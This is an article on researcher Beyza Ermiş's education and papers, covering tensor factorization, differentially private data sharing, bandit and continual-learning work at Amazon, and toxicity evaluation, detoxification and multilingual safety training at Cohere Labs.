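# Beyza Ermiş: education, work at Amazon and research at Cohere Labs

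## Education and doctoral research in Istanbul

Beyza Ermiş is a machine learning researcher who did graduate study at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, worked in applied research at Amazon in Berlin, and then joined Cohere Labs, the research lab of the AI company Cohere. The lab was called Cohere For AI until 2025. The surname appears as Ermis in several papers.

The public record of Ermiş's years in Istanbul consists mainly of two theses, the web page of the supervisor's research group, and publication lists such as the *Beyza Ermis* entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography. Affiliation lines on papers fill some of the gaps. They link an author to an institution around the time of a paper, but don't include job titles or starting dates.

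The title page of Ermiş's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Approaches for Privacy Preserving Data Sharing* (2020), lists three degrees in computer engineering: a bachelor's from Bilkent University in 2010, and a master's in 2012 and a doctorate in 2020 from Boğaziçi University. Ali Taylan Cemgil supervised the master's and doctoral theses. Evrim Acar, then at the University of Copenhagen, sat on the master's committee with Arzucan Özgür and co-wrote Ermiş's first papers. The doctoral thesis acknowledgements name İlker Birbil, Aybek Korugan, Cem Say and Sinan Yıldırım as committee and jury members.

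### Filling gaps in one table with the help of another

Ermiş's master's thesis, *Probabilistic Tensor Factorization for Link Prediction* (2012), is about using observed links to infer whether two things are linked, and how strongly. A customer who buys a product has a link to it, so recommending products amounts to predicting missing links. This is difficult because most customers have bought almost nothing in the catalogue, which leaves a model very little data to learn from.

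Tensor factorization is one way to make such guesses. A tensor is a table with any number of dimensions, and factorization approximates it by combining a few smaller tables, called factors. In a table of film ratings, each user and each film gets a short row of numbers, all of the same length. The model predicts a rating by multiplying the user's row and the film's row entry by entry and adding up the products, so it can also fill empty cells. *Coupled* factorization factorizes several tables at once, using a shared factor wherever they describe the same things.

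That helps, for example, when two users have rated films A and B, nobody has rated film C, and a separate table records how much of each film is thriller and how much is comedy.

| Film | User 1's rating | User 2's rating | Thriller | Comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| C | ? | ? | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The ratings alone can't predict anything for film C, because its row in the film factor could hold any numbers and the model would fit the known ratings equally well. The genre table makes a prediction possible. If film A has the row (1, 0), film B has (0, 1) and film C has (0.75, 0.25), the model reproduces the genre table exactly. To match the known ratings, user 1 then needs the row (5, 1) and user 2 needs (2, 4). The predictions for film C are therefore 4 for user 1 (5 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25) and 2.5 for user 2 (2 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.25). Other exact fits with two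 numbers per row give the same predictions, because the genre table always makes C's row three quarters of A's plus one quarter of B's.

Real tables never fit exactly, so the algorithm searches for factors that keep the total error small. It starts from positive numbers and repeatedly multiplies each factor by a correction ratio. This ratio is above one where the model's estimates for known cells are too low. A mask keeps the unknown cells out of the calculation. Where two tables share a factor, both contribute to its correction.

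Ermis, Acar and Cemgil (2012), in *Link Prediction via Generalized Coupled Tensor Factorisation*, first tried this on UCLAF, a dataset drawn from people's GPS traces. After cleaning, it covers 146 users, 168 locations and 5 kinds of activity, such as shopping or sport. The main table X₁ has a 1 wherever user *i* did activity *k* at location *j*, and fewer than 1% of its cells contain one. Two further tables record how often users visited locations (X₂) and which points of interest each location has (X₃). In the simplest version of the model, known as CP, the three approximations are:

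X₁(i, j, k) ≈ Σᵣ A(i, r) B(j, r) C(k, r)

X₂(i, m) ≈ Σᵣ A(i, r) D(m, r)

X₃(j, n) ≈ Σᵣ B(j, r) E(n, r)

The user factor A appears in the first two lines and the location factor B in the first and last. The model uses a separate factor, D, for the locations in X₂. Anyone who shops at a place must also visit it, but because of D, the visits in X₂ provide information about a user's general habits and not directly about the cell being predicted.

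Ermiş, Acar and Cemgil give the fullest results in the journal version, *Link prediction in heterogeneous data via generalized coupled tensor factorization* (2013). They hid a share of the cells in X₁, fitted each model with two components, and averaged the results over ten runs. Their score, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen absent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With 80% of the cells hidden, CP scored 0.867 on X₁ alone and 0.937 when X₁ was coupled to the other two tables. With 90% hidden, they found no solution with the uncoupled model, while the coupled one still scored 0.869.

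Those scores use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure error. With squared distance instead, uncoupled CP scored only 0.808 at 80% hidden. Switching from squared distance to Kullback–Leibler added 0.059 and coupling added 0.070, so the choice of measure mattered nearly as much as the extra data. Ermiş and colleagues emphasize this point, and a larger test on Digg, a site where users voted and commented on news stories, supports it. The Digg comment table covers 9,583 users, 44,005 stories and 241,800 comments. With 90% of it hidden, coupled CP scored 0.882 using a third measure, the Itakura–Saito divergence, compared with 0.824 using Kullback–Leibler and 0.810 using squared distance. Tucker, a more flexible relative of CP that lets every component interact with every other, performed better than CP on UCLAF but worse on Digg, where it also took more than four times as long.

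It is less clear why Itakura–Saito performs best on Digg. In experiments on synthetic data, the best measure was the one that matched the distribution that generated the data, and the paper concludes that Digg probably follows a gamma distribution. That can only be a loose description, because a gamma distribution is continuous and the table contains only zeros and ones.

The authors also tested the situation of film C, which researchers on recommender systems call the cold-start problem. They deleted all activity for 10 users, then for 50. A model of X₁ alone has no data on such users, but the coupled models could still predict their links from the side tables.

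All these experiments gave each table the same weight, although one table may be much noisier than another. Ermiş worked on this problem with Umut Şimşekli, another of Cemgil's doctoral students. Their joint papers from 2013 and 2015, listed in dblp, cover learning the weights and combining different error measures in one model.

### A faster method, with Guillaume Bouchard

Tables of zeros and ones can also require a lot of computation. The natural error measure for yes-or-no data is the logistic loss, but computing it means visiting every cell, and almost all the cells are zeros. In *Iterative Splits of Quadratic Bounds for Scalable Binary Tensor Factorization*, a 2014 conference paper, Ermis and Bouchard start from the observation that squared error avoids this problem. When the square is expanded, the zeros contribute only to the sum of squared predictions, which can be computed from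 a few small matrices built from the factors. For a tensor with a thousand entries along each of its three sides, 100,000 ones and 100 components, they estimate that this reduces the computation by a factor of 5,000.

Squared error is fast but often inaccurate on binary data. As a compromise, they replace the logistic loss with a quadratic curve that never falls below it, and minimize that curve with the fast formula. Because one curve for the whole tensor fits loosely, the algorithm splits the tensor into blocks and gives each its own curve. At each step it splits the block whose predictions vary most in size. A final variant computes the exact logistic loss on blocks dense enough to make that worthwhile.

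On MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings with 943 users and 1,682 films, the full logistic loss took about 31 hours and reached an AUC of 0.985. The block method with exact loss on dense blocks reached 0.978 in 22 minutes, and plain squared error reached 0.851 in 6 minutes. An eighty-fold speedup seems worthwhile for a drop of less than 0.01 in AUC, though the gap was wider on some of the other datasets.

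The paper lists Ermiş at Boğaziçi's Department of Computer Engineering and Guillaume Bouchard at the Xerox Research Centre Europe in Meylan, France. It credits two European Union projects for funding and mentions no Xerox post or internship for Ermiş, who appears to have collaborated from Istanbul. Xerox applied for a patent on the method, with Bouchard and Ermiş as the inventors.

### Sharing data without exposing people

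Coupling tables is easy when one researcher has them all, but different companies or hospitals often own them, and the people in the tables may not want their records shared. Ermiş's doctoral thesis addresses this problem. In its standard scenario, several data sites each hold their own users' ratings of the same items. The goal is for the sites to learn the item factor together without sharing the ratings, but even a shared factor can reveal something about individual users.

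Ermiş uses differential privacy to limit what it can betray. A randomized algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets X and Y that differ in a single data point, and for any set R of possible outputs,

P(A(X) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · P(A(Y) ∈ R) + δ

In words, adding or changing one record can make any given outcome only slightly more likely. ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for exceptional cases. Suppose an outcome has a 20% chance without one person's record. At ε = 0.1, its chance with the record is at most 22.1% plus δ, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. At ε = 1, the limit rises to about 54% plus δ. At ε = 10, the multiplier e^ε is around 22,000, so the formula alone guarantees almost nothing.

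The thesis builds factorization models for two settings that differ in who adds the noise. In the centralized setting, a trusted curator collects the raw data and randomizes the output. In the local setting, people randomize their own data before sending it, so they need not trust a curator. One of the local versions learns the shared factor only from the randomized data, while another lets each site combine its own original data with randomized copies from the other sites. *Data Sharing via Differentially Private Coupled Matrix Factorization* (2020), a journal article by Ermiş and Cemgil on this work, also distinguishes between protecting each individual user and protecting a site's whole portion of the data.

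The noise comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian model yields a whole distribution over possible factors, the posterior, instead of one best answer. Releasing a random draw from the posterior is a randomized algorithm, and it is private under the right conditions. Suppose changing one record can shift the log-likelihood of any candidate answer by at most B. The posterior density is the prior times the likelihood, divided by a normalizing constant. The likelihood and the constant can each change by a factor of at most e^B, so the density changes by a factor of at most e^(2B). One draw therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 2B and δ = 0.

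Drawing exact samples is impractical for large models, so Ermiş uses an approximate method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step takes a small batch of data, adjusts the factors slightly to improve the fit, and adds Gaussian noise. Sampling requires this noise, because without it the procedure would settle on a single answer. If the algorithm also limits how much the data can change the factors at each step, the same noise can hide any one person's contribution.

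However, every step consults the data again and uses up some of the privacy budget. Over thousands of steps, the total loss can grow so large that the guarantee becomes useless, or the noise needed to limit it can obscure the signal. Much of the thesis's privacy analysis is about how to add up these losses. It compares a standard method, advanced composition, with a newer one, zero-concentrated differential privacy, which gives tighter totals and so lets the algorithm add much less noise for the same guarantee.

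In the thesis's MovieLens experiments, Ermiş varied the privacy budget (ε of 10, 1 and 0.1) and the number of sites (1, 2, 5 and 10), and measured the root mean square error of the predicted ratings. At the strictest setting, ε = 0.1, she also compared the method with two earlier private recommenders. Across the factorization experiments, she reports that predictions improved as more sites joined and that private learning across sites beat learning at a single site, which gives sites a reason to take part.

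In the earlier papers, an additional shared factor simply added information. When privacy must be protected, each factor the sites share may also require more noise. The thesis treats the question of when the extra sharing is worthwhile as open, to be settled by experiment.

The last part of the doctorate moves from factorization to neural networks, on the grounds that a tensor factorization with suitable nonlinear functions added becomes a kind of network. *Differentially Private Dropout* (Ermiş, 2017) builds on dropout, a common technique that randomly disturbs a network's units during training so that the network does not memorize its examples. Since dropout already adds noise, Ermiş proposes setting the dropout rate so that the noise also meets a chosen privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Variational Dropout* (Ermis and Cemgil, 2017) applies the same reasoning to a Bayesian form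 of dropout.

The thesis describes this protection as coming "for free", which is true only if the noise needed for privacy is no more than the amount that would benefit the network anyway. A strict privacy budget may well require more. In tests on MNIST and DIGITS, two image datasets of handwritten digits, with ε between 0.5 and 10, Ermiş found that dropout with the tighter privacy accounting beat competing private methods, especially when the budget was small. A separate paper with Yıldırım, which dblp dates to 2019, returns to Bayesian sampling and presents a sampler whose individual moves are differentially private.

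By then, Ermiş was no longer working on the doctorate full-time in Istanbul. Boğaziçi University's page for Cemgil's group lists Ermiş as a doctoral student since 2012, still in the thesis phase, and adds "Now at Amazon, Berlin". The page is undated but has entries as late as 2018.

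## Applied research at Amazon in Berlin

Ermiş joined Amazon before finishing the doctorate and stayed until about 2022. The earliest paper from these years is *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, by Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues (2018). According to its acknowledgements, Claire Vernade started the work while at Amazon in Berlin, in close collaboration with Ermiş and others, so Ermiş was probably there by 2018. The latest paper to list Amazon as Ermiş's employer is *Memory Efficient Continual Learning with Transformers*, by Ermis, Zappella and colleagues (2022).

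Ermiş's listed affiliation was "Amazon, Berlin" on the papers published in 2020 and Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing division, by 2022. The listed affiliation of Giovanni Zappella, who co-wrote all the Amazon papers discussed here, changed in the same way, so the two may have switched units together. Cédric Archambeau, also at AWS in Berlin, was a regular co-author from 2021.

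### Learning from clicks

Ermiş's first projects at Amazon were on bandit problems, in which a system repeatedly chooses among several options and gets feedback only on the one it chose. For example, a shop that shows a customer one product can see whether the customer buys it, but not whether another product would have sold. The system must balance showing what has worked so far against trying alternatives. Researchers measure its performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always making the best choice.

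Vernade and colleagues studied what happens when feedback is late. Customers may take hours to buy something, and those who decide against it send no signal, so the system can't distinguish a refusal from a purchase that hasn't happened yet.

Their solution is a cut-off of *m* rounds. The algorithm counts every silence as a "no", changes it to a "yes" if a purchase arrives within *m* rounds, and ignores anything later. This makes all its estimates too low by the same factor, τ, which is the share of purchases that arrive in time. If two products have true purchase rates of 10% and 8%, and τ is 0.63, the estimates tend towards 6.3% and 5.0%, so the better product still ranks first. Because the most recent choices are still pending, the algorithm also widens its margin of uncertainty, then picks the option with the highest plausible value.

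Vernade and colleagues proved that when *d* features describe each option, regret after *T* rounds is at most about (*d*√*T* + *md*)/τ, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero. A longer cut-off lowers this bound by raising τ but increases it by raising *m*. In simulations of 3,000 rounds with an average delay of 100 rounds, cut-offs of 100 and 500 both led to a total regret of roughly 100. When the average delay was 500 and the cut-off 100, fewer than a fifth of the rewards arrived in time, and regret was still growing steadily at the end.

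The argument assumes that delays are unrelated to the option shown. If customers take longer to decide on expensive products, τ differs between products and their order can change. Researchers have since studied delays that depend on the reward, and *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) cites some of that work as well as the Amazon paper.

Clicks are also misleading when a page shows several items, because people look at the top ones more. In *Learning to Rank in the Position Based Model with Bandit Feedback*, Ermis, Ernst and colleagues (2020) handle this by splitting the chance of a click in two:

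P(click on item *a* in position ℓ) = P(visitor looks at position ℓ) × P(item *a* is relevant)

A top banner that every visitor sees might get clicks from 10% of them, while a lower banner that only a quarter see gets clicks from 5% of all visitors. The lower banner is more attractive, because 20% of the people who saw it clicked on it. The paper adds a correction for this difference in visibility to two standard bandit algorithms.

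An algorithm that ignores position can do worse than random selection. In a simulation with 20 positions and yes-or-no rewards, the standard algorithm LinUCB collected a total reward of about 20,900 without correcting for position, less than half the 42,600 from random selection. With the correction, it collected 53,500 when it was given how often people looked at each position, and 51,400 when it estimated this from the clicks.

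The team also ran two live tests on the landing page of a large music streaming service, which the paper does not name. In the first, half the customers saw 13 banners in a fixed order chosen by people, while the other half saw 13 that the algorithm had picked from 50 and ordered. The algorithm's version led to 17% more plays from that part of the page and 2.3% more from the page as a whole. Correcting for position does not explain all of the increase, since the algorithm also had more banners to choose from and could personalize them. The second test, in the summer of 2019, compared the algorithm with a stronger recommender, an existing one based on matrix factorization, and plays from the banners rose by 7.6%. Matrix factorization is the two-dimensional case of the methods Ermiş had studied in Istanbul.

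Estimating the position effect automatically was harder in practice than in simulation. In a follow-up test, a version with hand-tuned position values scored about 5% higher than the automatic one on a standard ranking measure. Ermiş and colleagues traced the problem partly to the random starting values of the estimation procedure.

### Continual learning with a fixed number of adapters

In 2021, Ermiş's research shifted from choosing content to training models on a series of tasks. Ermiş, Zappella and Archambeau wrote *Towards robust episodic meta-learning* (2021, listed in dblp), about training a model on many small tasks so that it can learn new ones from few examples. The main project at AWS, though, was continual learning.

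Ermis, Zappella and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that uses a model to tag its articles by topic. New topics, such as COVID-19 after 2019, require new tags. An editor could train the model on a few hundred articles with the new tag, but a neural network trained only on new examples tends to overwrite what it learned from the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on all the articles avoids this but takes more computation with each new tag.

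One remedy is to leave the main network unchanged and train small add-on modules called adapters. The experiments used BERT, a language model built on the transformer, the standard architecture for such models. Each adapter module reduces a layer's 768 numbers to 48, applies a simple nonlinear function, and expands the result back to 768, which takes 2 × 768 × 48 + 768 + 48 = 74,544 parameters. Two modules in each of BERT's 12 layers add about 1.8 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. If every task has its own set of modules (each set is called one adapter in the paper), nothing is forgotten, because training on a new task doesn't change the old parameters. But 60 tasks then need 108 million extra parameters, almost as many as BERT has.

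The team's method, Adaptive Distillation of Adapters (ADA), keeps a fixed pool of adapters, usually four. The first four tasks each get their own adapter. When a fifth task arrives, ADA trains a temporary adapter for it and picks one from the pool to merge it with. It then trains a replacement to reproduce the old adapter's outputs on the old tasks and the temporary adapter's outputs on the new task. This step, called distillation, needs example inputs but no labels, because the existing adapters supply the answers to copy. The replacement takes the old adapter's place in the pool, and a lookup table records which adapter serves which task. Each task also keeps its own small output layer, so memory still grows, but only by 768 numbers for each yes-or-no task.

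ADA chooses which adapter to merge by scoring how informative each adapter's features already are about the new task's labels. One such score, TransRate, is H(Z) − H(Z|Y), the amount by which knowing the labels Y reduces uncertainty about the features Z. The rationale is that merging should change little if the old features already suit the new task. Ermis and colleagues say they know of no clear relation between this kind of score and forgetting, but choosing at random gave poor results.

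They tested ADA on computer science abstracts, Reuters news stories and Wikipedia articles, with 100 training examples per task, and then on a mixture of all three. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one. AdapterFusion stores an adapter for every task and combines these adapters to make predictions.

| Method | Adapters stored | Abstracts (20 tasks) | Reuters (20 tasks) | Wikipedia (60 tasks) | Mixture (200 tasks) |
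|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | One per task | 87.2 | 91.8 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| AdapterFusion | One per task | 90.5 | 95.7 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| ADA, pool of one | 2 | 77.2 | 82.5 | 77.0 | 72.9 |
| ADA, pool of four, TransRate | 5 | 89.8 | 95.1 | 85.8 | 81.2 |

With a pool of four, ADA came within a percentage point of AdapterFusion on the three single datasets while storing 5 adapters instead of 20 or 60. On the 200-task mixture, the gap widened to 2.1 points. The paper's tables give inconsistent parameter totals, so the number of adapters is the safer measure of the saving. ADA also made predictions on Reuters about five times faster than AdapterFusion, because it uses only one adapter at a time, but training on Wikipedia took 5.6% longer.

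ADA beat separate adapters on all three single datasets, which is more surprising because separate adapters can't forget anything. This is probably because merging lets similar tasks share their very small training sets. The advantage shrank or disappeared when each task had more examples. Ermiş's earlier work on coupled tables relied on a similar effect, in which a shared factor made up for missing data.

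Simpler methods did worse. Retraining all of BERT on each new task worked for only the first two or three tasks. Experience replay, which mixes stored examples from old tasks into the new training data, worked for about half the sequence of tasks before accuracy fell.

ADA has two practical limitations. It must be told which task each input belongs to, which makes the problem easier than if it had to infer the task. It also stored 500 to 1,000 old inputs for distillation, which may be a problem if they are private. In *Continual Learning with Transformers for Image Classification*, Ermis, Zappella and colleagues (2022) suggest using outside data instead.

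That companion paper applies ADA to two standard image datasets, CIFAR100 and MiniImageNet. On yes-or-no tasks, ADA again matched AdapterFusion. When each task had five classes, accuracy fell slightly after a number of tasks, which Ermis and colleagues attribute to the adapters running out of capacity. Larger adapters or a bigger pool should help, but would reduce the method's memory savings.

### Cutting the cost of tuning

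Before training a model, someone has to choose settings such as the learning rate, and testing many combinations can take far more computation than the final training run. A common method called ASHA trains all the candidates briefly, gives the best third more training, and repeats this up to a maximum amount of training set by the user. *PASHA* (Bohdal, Balles and colleagues, 2022) starts with a low maximum and raises it only while the ranking of the candidates keeps changing. The search stops once two successive rounds produce the same ranking.

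Training is noisy, so two nearly equal candidates may keep swapping places indefinitely. PASHA therefore treats small differences as ties, and it sets the threshold for a tie using pairs of candidates that repeatedly overtake each other. On the CIFAR-100 image task, this step raised PASHA's speed from 1.1 to 3.4 times that of ASHA, at about the same accuracy.

The largest speedup was 15.5 times, on a German–English translation task, where the search took 2.8 hours instead of 43.7. However, training every candidate for one pass through the data and choosing the best was just as accurate on that task and took 0.6 hours. This shortcut is unreliable, though. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, it reached 63.4% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for PASHA and 75.1% for ASHA. PASHA's speedup on ImageNet was 1.9 times.

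Ondrej Bohdal, of the University of Edinburgh, did this work as an intern at AWS in Berlin. The ICLR 2023 version lists Ermiş at Cohere For AI and four of the co-authors, including Zappella and Archambeau, still at AWS.

### From adapters to large language models

While at Cohere, Ermiş returned to continual learning in two papers with Çağatay Yıldız of the University of Tübingen. Boğaziçi University lists Yıldız and Cem Subakan, a co-author of the second paper, as former master's students in Cemgil's group. Both papers are about continual pretraining, in which a language model already trained on a broad collection of text is trained further on more specialized text.

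They use perplexity to measure how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or part of one). A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Yıldız, Punia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, trained models on 159 subject areas, one after another, and found that the order matters. When similar subjects followed each other, the smallest version of GPT-2 reached an average perplexity of 19.5 on the subject it had just been trained on, better than the 20.4 from training a fresh copy on each subject. But the final model averaged 27.5 across all the subjects, hardly better than the 27.9 it started with. Random order gave a slightly worse average on each new subject, 21.0, but a much better final average across all subjects, 22.5. For the largest GPT-2, the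 final averages for the two orders were almost identical, 15.3 and 15.2, so a poor order may mainly harm small models.

In the second paper, *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024) trained models on a single subject and tested them on new text from the same subject. Perplexity improved for research papers but often got worse for Wikipedia articles. This doesn't contradict the earlier averages, because 130 of the 159 subjects in them came from research papers.

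Öncel and colleagues found that the damage was greatest where the new text most resembled the model's original training data, and that most of the damage came from a few tokens, such as line breaks, that are unrelated to the subject. A model could therefore have learned more about a topic and still scored worse. Similarity may not be the cause, since the similar texts all came from Wikipedia and the dissimilar ones from research papers, and the two sources may differ in formatting.

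Later research has found related effects in other settings. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse after instruction training than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a formula that predicts a model's loss during continual pretraining from the shift in the data and the learning rate. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) reports that forgetting remains the main risk and that mixing in old training data is still often an effective remedy.

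## The move to Cohere and work on multilingual safety

Ermiş moved from Amazon to Cohere For AI in 2022 or early 2023. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023), released in April 2023, lists Ermiş's affiliation as Cohere For AI but gives no job title.

Cohere is based in Toronto, and Fortune (2025) describes its research lab as a nonprofit. The lab was still new when Ermiş arrived; Cohere announced the lab's first anniversary in June 2023. Much of the lab's research is part of Aya, a project that builds language models and datasets for up to 101 languages.

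Sara Hooker, previously a research scientist at Google, joined in 2022 to lead the lab, according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*. Hooker co-wrote all three of Ermiş's toxicity papers and much of the later safety work. Luiza Pozzobon, who was also at the University of Campinas in Brazil, worked on the same three papers. Marzieh Fadaee and Julia Kreutzer joined Ermiş on the later safety papers. Their web pages list Fadaee as a senior research scientist at the lab and Kreutzer as a research scientist. Kreutzer had worked on machine translation at Google. Fadaee later succeeded Hooker as head of the lab.

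### When the toxicity detector changes

Toxicity here means insults, threats, hate speech and similar text. Researchers often measure it with Google's Perspective API, an online service that scores a text from 0 to 1. The score estimates how likely the text is to be rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion, and a text that scores above 0.5 counts as toxic. The service's maintainers don't announce every update, and users can't go back to an older version.

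To see how this affects published research, Pozzobon and colleagues sent old texts back to the service. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 web sentences, each split into a prompt for a language model and a continuation. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 in the scores published in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023. Some of the old scores were plainly wrong. The score of one prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The detector may well have improved, but papers were comparing new scores with old ones.

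HELM, a public benchmark run from Stanford University, had this problem. It had scored 37 models over about six months and kept the original results. When the team rescored the same outputs in April 2023, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models, many of them Cohere's own, hardly moved.

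Research on reducing toxicity had the same weakness. UDDIA, a method published a few months earlier, had a worst-case toxicity score of 33.2% in its own paper and 23.6% after rescoring. That paper had compared UDDIA's score with scores copied from a 2021 study. When everything was rescored, UDDIA looked worse relative to competing methods than it had before.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all texts at the same time. They also suggest that benchmarks keep a control set, rescore it whenever they add a model, and redo all the results if the control set's scores have changed. Rescoring makes comparisons fairer, but it only works for texts that researchers have released. It also doesn't show whether the detector is right.

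### Steering a model with examples

Toxic language also changes, and retraining a model to keep up takes a lot of computation. *Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) leaves the model unchanged and retrieves examples from two collections, called datastores, one toxic and one non-toxic. Each entry pairs a numerical representation of some text with the word that came next.

Before the model writes a word, Goodtriever searches each datastore for the entries most similar to the text so far. These entries vote on the next word, and closer matches count for more. The method then combines the two votes with the model's own prediction:

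p(w) ∝ p_model(w) × (p_non-toxic(w) / p_toxic(w))^α

Suppose the model gives an insult a probability of 0.3 and a neutral word 0.2. The insult gets 0.02 from the non-toxic datastore and 0.04 from the toxic one, while the neutral word gets 0.04 and 0.02. With α = 2, the insult's weight becomes 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.075 and the neutral word's becomes 0.2 × 2² = 0.8, which makes the neutral word more than ten times as likely as the insult.

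DExperts, the leading earlier method, uses the same formula, but instead of datastores it has two additional language models, one trained on toxic text and the other on non-toxic text. The main measure for comparing the methods was expected maximum toxicity, which is the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. For GPT-2 Large, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22 with Goodtriever and to 0.21 with DExperts.

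Goodtriever was faster, however, taking 0.0189 seconds to produce 20 tokens compared with 0.0334 for DExperts, the reported 43% cut in latency. GPT-2 alone took 0.0107 seconds, so Goodtriever still took 77% longer than using no mitigation. Goodtriever adds no model parameters, whereas DExperts triples them, but the parameter count excludes Goodtriever's datastores, which held about 51 million tokens.

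Much smaller datastores also worked. With about 1.5 million tokens labelled by Perspective, toxicity fell to 0.18, lower than with the full human-labelled set. That may be partly because toxicity was also measured with Perspective.

The datastores are especially useful in continual learning, Ermiş's main subject at Amazon. The team added toxic comments about five demographic groups, one group at a time. When they trained DExperts on only the newest group, it forgot the earlier ones and so did not improve as groups were added. Goodtriever only needed new entries in its toxic datastore, and it did about as well as a version of DExperts retrained on all the data at every step.

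Pozzobon and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on Perspective's definition of toxicity and did not check whether their method increases bias against marginalized groups. They also warn that someone could swap the datastores to make a model more toxic.

### Nine languages

The next study, *From One to Many*, tested Goodtriever and DExperts beyond English. Ermiş is the last author on the preprint by Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024), but the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology papers, lists Ermiş as first author of the published version.

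Six of the nine languages have plentiful data (English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish) and three have less (Arabic, Hindi and Korean). The base model was mGPT, which covers 61 languages. Because large sets of labelled toxic comments are rare outside English, the team machine-translated 3,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic English comments. They reported the percentage reduction in expected maximum toxicity for each language, since Perspective's raw scores aren't comparable across languages.

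| Training data | Languages tested | Reduction with Goodtriever | Reduction with DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments written in each language | Six with plentiful data | 38% | 28% |
| Comments translated from English | Six with plentiful data | 44% | 32% |
| The same comments translated into every language | Arabic, Hindi, Korean | 31% | 12% |

These results favour retrieval over fine-tuning, but the advantage depends on the data. When the team translated different comments into each language, DExperts' toxicity reduction in Arabic, Hindi and Korean rose from 12% to 43%, above the 31% that Goodtriever achieved with identical comments. Fine-tuning can transfer what it learns between languages through shared parameters, so more varied examples help. Goodtriever can't do this, and it worked better when every language had the same comments. It was also less sensitive to the order in which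 languages were added, which shifted its toxicity scores by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.10 for DExperts.

Translated comments worked better than originals, which is surprising because translation tends to make toxic text milder. When the team translated 1,000 toxic English comments, Perspective's scores fell in every language except Portuguese. Pozzobon and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that much of Perspective's multilingual training data was translated from English, so the detector may work better on translated text. If so, part of the apparent benefit comes from the measuring tool. The test prompts were also translated templates, and the team acknowledges that some may be unnatural or culturally insensitive.

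### Global and local harm

Translated tests can miss harms that are specific to one culture. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian et al., 2024), which Ermiş co-wrote with Kreutzer, Fadaee, Hooker and others, distinguishes global harm, which people recognize almost everywhere, from local harm, which requires cultural or historical knowledge to recognize. A question about how to kill oneself is globally harmful. An example of local harm is a Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao, an indigenous group that the Philippine education system has left out, shouldn't be educated.

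Paid native speakers wrote 7,419 harmful prompts in Arabic, English, Filipino, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish. They labelled 34% of the prompts as local, from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

The prompts were too few to train a model on directly, so the team used 100 in each language as seeds and had Command R+, a Cohere model, write variations. Command R+ and an Aya model then answered each one, and OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the better answer. In the main experiments, these safety examples made up 15% of the training data, and the rest were ordinary requests. The experiments covered six languages, leaving out Filipino and Serbian because the Aya 23 model the team trained doesn't support them.

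The team compared two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the preferred answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses the rejected ones, by minimizing this loss:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)])

Here x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of π from before training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22.

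The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to harmful prompts, and how often GPT-4 preferred that model's answers over the base model's for ordinary requests.

| Model | Harmful, according to GPT-4 | Harmful, according to people | Win rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.8% | 56.7% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.2% | 25.6% | 67.4% |
| DPO alone | 22.3% | 38.3% | 48% |
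| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% | 71% |

Aakanksha and colleagues favour combining both methods because this had the best win rate, although supervised fine-tuning alone was slightly safer according to GPT-4 and the human raters. On a separate test with the same prompts translated into all six languages, the combination reduced harmful answers by 54.7% and supervised fine-tuning by 56.6%. Safety training didn't have to make answers to ordinary requests worse, but the base model remained the best at translation.

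The paper describes the agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters as high. Both ranked the four models in the same order, but the human raters found roughly twice as much harm, and the two agreed on only 67% of the base model's answers. After the combined training, the human raters still judged nearly a third of the answers to these deliberately provocative prompts to be harmful.

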